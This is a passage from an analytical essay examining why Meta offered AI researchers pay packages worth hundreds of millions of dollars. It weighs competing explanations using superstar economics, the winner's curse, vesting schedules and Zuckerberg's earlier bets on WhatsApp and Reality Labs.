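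Meta would also give up less than its competitors by complying with the request, because choosing posts and advertisements and running Muse presumably count as serving people. If every laboratory complied, those closest to automating their own research would give up the most. Even so, Zuckerberg's emphasis had changed since July 2025, when he offered "glimpses" of AI improving itself as evidence that superintelligence was in sight.

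In the same post, Wang said that he and Zuckerberg had delayed Muse for months because they were prioritizing safety. If that was the main reason, the delay is better evidence of what they expected than either man's essay, because Meta lost users and revenue by waiting. They would have been very reluctant to wait if they thought the first company to build superintelligence would take everything. But many trial versions of Muse had failed some of Wang's own tests, so Meta might have held it back for months anyway because it didn't work well enough.

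## Which explanation of the offers fits the record best

Analysts have given at least five reasons for Meta's offers. Zuckerberg may have expected superintelligence soon, or thought the stakes were enormous whatever the date. Meta may have had to pay more because it was behind, or it may have been protecting its advertising and consumer products. Or Zuckerberg, who controls a company with plenty of cash, may simply have been making another large bet. Several of these can be true at once, but each would probably have led Meta to behave a little differently, so its behaviour is some guide to which mattered most.

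### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that Zuckerberg believes what he says about superintelligence. Advisor Perspectives' *Zuckerberg’s $100 Million AI Job Offers Are Paying Off* (2025) describes him as trying to build "god-like AI" and says he has "a viable shot at getting there first". He could want to get there first without expecting to get there soon. If he did expect to get there within two or three years, he would have hurried, hired people who could train frontier models and lost patience with long-term research, and he did all three. But a company competing with OpenAI for chatbot users would have done much the same, so these facts are only weak evidence that he expected superintelligence soon.

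The second explanation doesn't depend on when Meta expects AGI to arrive. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, says the laboratories seem to be racing to automate much of human labour, a prize potentially worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is $10 trillion a year, raising Meta's chance of winning it by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100 million a year. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer an example that doesn't require superintelligence. Meta's profit in 2024 was $62.4 billion, so a 10% increase would add about $6.2 billion a year. Goldfarb said that someone who raised profit by that much would be underpaid at $100 million.

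Someone with this view would spend heavily on both chips and people, and would keep spending even if the expected date slipped by a few years. Meta's behaviour through 2026 fits that well. But high stakes alone don't explain why Meta paid so much more than other laboratories pursuing the same goal.

John Herrman of New York magazine thought the offers revealed more about Meta's unpopularity than about Zuckerberg's faith in AI. Futurism reports his view that so many people in the industry dislike Zuckerberg that he has to bribe them. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*, likewise thought the refusals reflected worse on Meta than the sums did. If they are right, Meta would have to pay more than the leading laboratories for the same people, and many would still refuse. Both happened, and we would not expect either from optimism about AI alone.

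Ben Thompson thought Meta was defending its existing business. In *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in June 2025, he noted that Meta competes for people's attention and that chatbots were taking more and more of it. He had previously thought AI would mostly help Meta, but the "speed and desperation" of the recruiting persuaded him that the threat was larger than he had realised. His inference is reasonable, but he drew it from the spending itself, so it isn't independent evidence of why Meta spent the money.

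If Meta mainly wanted to protect its products, it would have aimed at consumers and cared less about having the most powerful model. Some evidence fits this explanation. In July 2025 The Information contrasted Zuckerberg's interest in "simpler things" with his competitors' talk of solving great scientific and medical problems. A year later, in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth said that having a state-of-the-art model alone "doesn't mean you win".

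Advertising gave Meta little reason to hire experts on reasoning models. Stratechery's *Facebook is Dead; Long Live Meta* points out that the advertising gains Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 came from recommendation systems, not language models. Those gains were about 5% more conversions (purchases or other actions that follow an ad) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. Patel and colleagues also thought generative AI threatened Meta less than it threatened Google. The need to protect consumer products from ChatGPT explains the hires better than advertising does.

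The fifth explanation is Zuckerberg's own willingness to make large bets. Stratechery called the spending on AI "a speculative bet like the metaverse bet", meaning the billions Meta had put into virtual worlds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Meta Offering $100 Million Salaries to Top OpenAI Researchers* summed up Meta's last decade as "extreme agency toward anywhere". This explanation fits the size of the offers and the speed of the Scale AI deal, but it doesn't show why he chose AI researchers or why he waited until 2025 to pay for them.

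Meta may also have wanted to deny talent to its competitors. Patel and colleagues wrote that Zuckerberg was "crushing the competitors" by raising their cost per employee. If his offers forced OpenAI to pay 1,000 people an extra $1.5 million each, it would spend $1.5 billion, while 15 recruits with $200 million packages would cost Meta $750 million a year. But an offer can raise a competitor's costs even if the researcher refuses it, so a company with this aim would have approached as many people as possible and cared little about how they would work together. Zuckerberg wanted about 50 people who could share one project, so hurting OpenAI was probably a welcome side effect.

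### Why slightly better researchers can earn far more

Pay on this scale doesn't require the recipient to be a hundred times better than a colleague. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. Epoch AI applies his argument to AI researchers and says it holds only if one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people are a poor substitute for one who is better. A plumber can serve only one household at a time, so the best plumber earns a few times what an average one does. A singer can reach everyone with a phone, and listeners won't accept two slightly worse singers in place of the best one.

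Suppose one researcher would improve a laboratory's training results by 1% and another, who is only 10% better, would improve them by 1.1%. The extra 0.1% is worth $18 million a year to a laboratory that spends $18 billion a year on compute for frontier models, which would be a quarter of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, but only $100,000 a year to one that spends $100 million.

Hiring more very good researchers may not make up for the lack of a star. In Epoch AI's example, a lab has enough compute to run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. A second very good researcher tends to reach the same two insights, so the lab still misses the third.

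Star researchers can have other kinds of value too. Amy Anton, who recruits AI staff for a venture capital firm, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a big name attracts other researchers, though she warned that companies shouldn't collect "a trophy case". Epoch AI adds that researchers know the results of expensive experiments that other laboratories haven't run.

Superstar economics explains why a few people at every frontier laboratory earn so much more than their colleagues. It applies equally to an executive who expects useful chatbots and one who expects superintelligence, provided that both spend the same amount on compute. OpenAI's models had even more users than Meta's, so by this theory OpenAI had at least as much reason to pay highly. Yet Meta's offers were several times higher than OpenAI's pay, so something else must account for the difference.

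### The winner's curse

Meta may also have overpaid because it made the highest bids. When several bidders want something of uncertain value, the winner is usually the one who overestimates it most, which economists call the winner's curse.

Suppose a researcher would be worth $50 million to any of five labs, but none of them knows this. Their estimates are $20 million, $35 million, $50 million, $65 million and $80 million, so they are correct on average. If each lab is willing to pay up to its own estimate, the bidding continues until the second most optimistic lab drops out at $65 million. The most optimistic lab then hires the researcher for slightly more than that and loses about $15 million. To avoid this, each lab should offer less than it thinks the researcher is worth, and reduce its offer further when there are many other bidders.

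A further problem is that a researcher's current employer knows their work better than an outsider can. According to Barron's *Tech Trader*, Bosworth told CNBC in June 2025 that OpenAI was matching some of Meta's offers. If OpenAI fought hardest for the people it valued most, Meta would have had more success with the others. Altman similarly claimed that Meta had gone far down its list, though he had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

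In *Mark Zuckerberg splurging on AI talent doesn't mean Meta will catch up*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2025) collected examples of expensive outsiders who failed. Disney lost $140 million on hiring Michael Ovitz, and Yahoo paid about $60 million for Google's Henrique de Castro, who lasted just over a year. Merrill Lynch offered bonuses of around $50 million before the 2008 crisis to mortgage traders whose trades later lost the firm billions. These examples show that a company can pay a great deal and get little, but Sonnenfeld and Tian chose them because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often such hires fail.

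The best reply to the winner's curse argument is that the same researcher can be worth different amounts to different laboratories. After Behemoth, Meta had more to gain than OpenAI from someone who could make a large training run succeed. If a researcher is worth $100 million to Meta and $50 million to OpenAI, Meta can pay $70 million and still gain $30 million. The models of October 2026 are some evidence that the recruits were capable, though they don't show whether Meta could have hired them for less. Goldfarb thought in 2025 that nobody could yet tell whether such researchers were overpaid or underpaid, and that is still mostly true.

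The winner's curse applies to beliefs about AI as well. If companies differ only in their estimates of what AI will be worth, the one with the highest estimate will pay the most for researchers, and its estimate will probably be too high. In 2025 the companies differed in other ways too, and Meta did not have the boldest forecasts.

### Laboratories that expected AGI sooner paid less

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That was sooner than the two to three years Zuckerberg mentioned in July, which was a planning assumption rather than a forecast. Yet Dario Amodei said that summer that Anthropic would not raise individual employees' pay in response to Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues.

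OpenAI did raise pay, but mostly by much smaller amounts. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' stock vest sooner. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and said shares in his company, xAI, had more room to grow. If a company's pay simply rose with its confidence that AGI was near, Anthropic and OpenAI should have paid at least as much as Meta.

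Anthropic and OpenAI could have expected AGI soon and still paid less than Meta. They had far less cash, and their employees already owned shares that would become very valuable if AGI arrived. People who believe in their employer will also work there for less than a competitor would have to pay them. A shared expectation that AGI is near can therefore let a laboratory pay less. Bosworth's remark to CNBC also suggests that OpenAI did match Meta in a few cases.

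A company's cash, its need for new people and its reputation all affect what it pays, and Meta differed from Anthropic in all three in the summer of 2025. So nobody can use pay to rank companies by how soon they expect AGI, and the comparison with Anthropic doesn't show that Zuckerberg thought AGI was far off.

### What it costs to hire from a leading laboratory

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation for shares that recruits gave up when they left their employers. Suppose a researcher at a leading laboratory holds $40 million in unvested shares and sees an even chance that their value will triple or stay the same. On average, the researcher expects the shares to be worth $80 million, so an $80 million offer from Meta would only make up for losing them.

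The researcher would also want compensation for the risk of joining a team that might fail. If there is an even chance of failure, and two years on a failed project would do $40 million of damage to the researcher's career and enjoyment of work, Meta has to add another $20 million. That brings the offer to $100 million. So far, the calculation has depended on the researcher's view of superintelligence but not on Zuckerberg's.

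Candidates did have these doubts. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Stratechery says some hesitated because of Meta's problems with its models that year and because repeated reorganisations had left them unsure who was in charge. Some who refused thought the idea of superintelligence was vague, or that Zuckerberg had no specific plan beyond hiring people. *Meta Pivots on AI Under the Cover of a Superb Quarter* (Lee, 2025) notes that Zuckerberg's July letter on superintelligence was aimed partly at his new team and potential recruits. If he could persuade more researchers, he would have to pay them less.

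Meta's results also varied by company. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) reported that it did better at OpenAI and at Apple, whose own model team had faltered, than at Thinking Machines Lab. According to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025), several people at Thinking Machines refused packages of $200 million to more than $1 billion. Meta disputed parts of the report and said it had made offers to only a handful of people there. Its success at Apple is easy to understand, since people on a struggling team give up less by leaving. Its success at OpenAI is harder to explain this way, but Meta contacted more than 100 people there and most stayed.

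The best objection is that being behind explains why the offers had to be so high, but not why Meta was willing to make them. Apple was also rich and behind, yet it let Ruoming Pang go without a counteroffer when Meta offered him more than Apple paid any of its leaders except its chief executive. Thompson wrote a few weeks earlier that Apple was nowhere near the cutting edge, but that AI did not immediately threaten its core business, because people would use chatbots on their iPhones anyway. Meta had no such protection. This is only one case, and Apple may have been worried about what its other employees would demand. Still, it suggests that a company pays this much only if it is behind and thinks staying behind would do it serious harm.

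Kopytoff wrote in July 2025 that Meta's lag was putting tens of billions of dollars of future profit at risk. If the figure was $50 billion, 15 recruits with $200 million packages would cost $3 billion and would pay for themselves by saving 6% of that profit. Fifty would cost $10 billion and would have to save 20%. So the fear of losing ordinary profits could justify 15 packages quite easily, but Zuckerberg would probably have needed to see larger stakes to justify 50.

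### Packages that last longer than the timelines

Meta's reported packages ran for four years, and its offer to Andrew Tulloch ran for at least six. This seems strange if Zuckerberg expected superintelligence in two or three years. Superintelligence would presumably be better than people at AI research, and Meta would then be paying its researchers $50 million a year for work its computers could do better.

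One possible answer is that Meta paid much of the money early. WIRED, as cited by Axios, reported that pay could exceed $100 million in the first year of a package worth up to $300 million over four years. That is at least a third of the total, compared with a quarter if Meta had spread the money evenly. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* also says that the part of the pay recruits could quickly turn into cash was sometimes much larger than the stock options that vest over many years at other companies. But a researcher who doubts that Meta will succeed also wants the money early, so early payment is about as likely if Meta was compensating recruits for that doubt.

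Long packages also keep researchers away from competitors. If Meta expected the next three years to be decisive, it would want its best people to still have a large sum in unvested shares at the end of year three. In that case, Meta offered the fourth year's pay mainly to keep researchers from leaving for OpenAI during the third year, rather than to pay for a fourth year of research.

The later payments might not have worried Zuckerberg. If Meta built superintelligence in 2028, another $50 million for someone who helped build it would be trivial, and if another company built it, the promised shares would probably be worth less. Four-year grants are also normal in the technology industry, so Meta may have used them without thinking about superintelligence.

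The length of the packages is therefore very weak evidence against short AGI timelines. A full vesting schedule would be more useful. If Meta had paid 80% of a package in the first two years, even to recruits who were confident of the company's success, that would be hard to explain unless Meta or the recruits expected AGI soon.

### WhatsApp and Reality Labs

Zuckerberg was making enormous bets long before he talked about AGI. In 2014 Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion, mostly in shares. That was nearly seven times Facebook's operating income for the previous year. The Scale AI investment was about 21% of Meta's operating income for 2024, so the WhatsApp deal was more than thirty times as large relative to operating income. WhatsApp kept its users, but Thompson wrote in August 2025 that advertising on it was still not a big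 source of revenue.

Facebook also bought Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, in 2014. Benedict's Newsletter (2025) reported that Reality Labs, the division that grew out of Oculus, had an operating loss of $4.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and that Meta had invested close to $100 billion in virtual and augmented reality since the purchase. That quarter's loss would have paid 50 researchers with $200 million packages for nearly two years.

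Thompson's *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg* (July 2026) is an imaginary speech to investors in which Zuckerberg confesses that he spent so much on virtual reality because he thought it was cool and wanted to own a platform. These motives are Thompson's guess, but Zuckerberg plainly didn't have to expect AGI in order to spend $100 billion on an uncertain technology.

Zuckerberg's earlier spending on WhatsApp and Reality Labs makes the offers weaker evidence that he expected superintelligence soon. Suppose there was a 60% chance he would make such offers if he expected it soon. An observer who didn't know about the earlier spending might estimate a 20% chance if he didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. After learning about it, the observer might raise the 20% to 50%, and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

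The history also shows that Zuckerberg can be wrong. He seems to have sincerely believed that headsets would be the next great computing platform, and after eleven years they had not repaid the investment. The size of a bet is evidence of how strongly he believes in it, but spending more doesn't make him more likely to be right.

A defender of the first explanation could reply that AI has displaced Zuckerberg's earlier bet on Reality Labs. In January 2026 he announced Meta Compute, a plan to win in AI through infrastructure, and Stratechery noted that it meant retreating from Reality Labs. If he merely liked large bets, he could have kept both. Someone who expected AGI soon would give up a project that might pay off in the 2030s, but so would someone who had lost money on headsets for eleven years. The retreat is therefore modest evidence at best for the first explanation.

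Zuckerberg also could not spend entirely as he liked. Susan Li has described calls with large investors in October 2022, when one portfolio manager wanted only to give her feedback and another asked why anyone should buy Meta's shares before its bets were ready to succeed. Thompson thinks she and Zuckerberg learned to deliver good advertising results first. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta's revenue grew 22%, partly because it showed people more short videos and more advertisements. The shares rose by more than 11% after it announced the results. Zuckerberg's votes let him ignore investors, but he was paying recruits largely in shares, so he had a practical reason to keep the price up.

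### How the explanations compare

The table gives a rough judgement of how probable each fact would be if one explanation were true and the others were not.

| Fact | Superintelligence soon | High stakes, date uncertain | Meta was behind | Protecting products | Founder's large bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers several times OpenAI's usual top pay | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High |
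| Many recruits had built reasoning models | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Great hurry in spring and summer 2025 | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Anthropic and Apple did not match the offers | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Capital expenditure doubled again in 2026 | High | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Meta's weak position best explains the pay, but it is least able to explain the capital expenditure, because a company that is behind can also give up and rent someone else's model. High stakes help explain why Meta invested instead. Together, the two explain why each researcher was so expensive and why Zuckerberg thought the expense was worthwhile. The stakes probably include protecting Meta's consumer products, since a personal agent made by OpenAI could draw people away from Instagram whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

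Another way to compare the explanations is to imagine the summer of 2025 without each of them in turn. If Llama 4 had been the best model in the world, Zuckerberg would have had little reason to offer anyone $200 million. If he had thought AI mattered no more to Meta than it did to Apple, he might not have tried to hire the researchers. If an ordinary board of directors had been in charge, Meta would probably have moved more slowly and made fewer offers. If Zuckerberg had expected superintelligence in fifteen years instead of three, he would probably still have made most of the same offers, though perhaps with less hurry and for somewhat less money, because Meta would still have had a failed model, an annual capital budget of about $70 billion and a competitor whose chatbot was taking up more of people's time.
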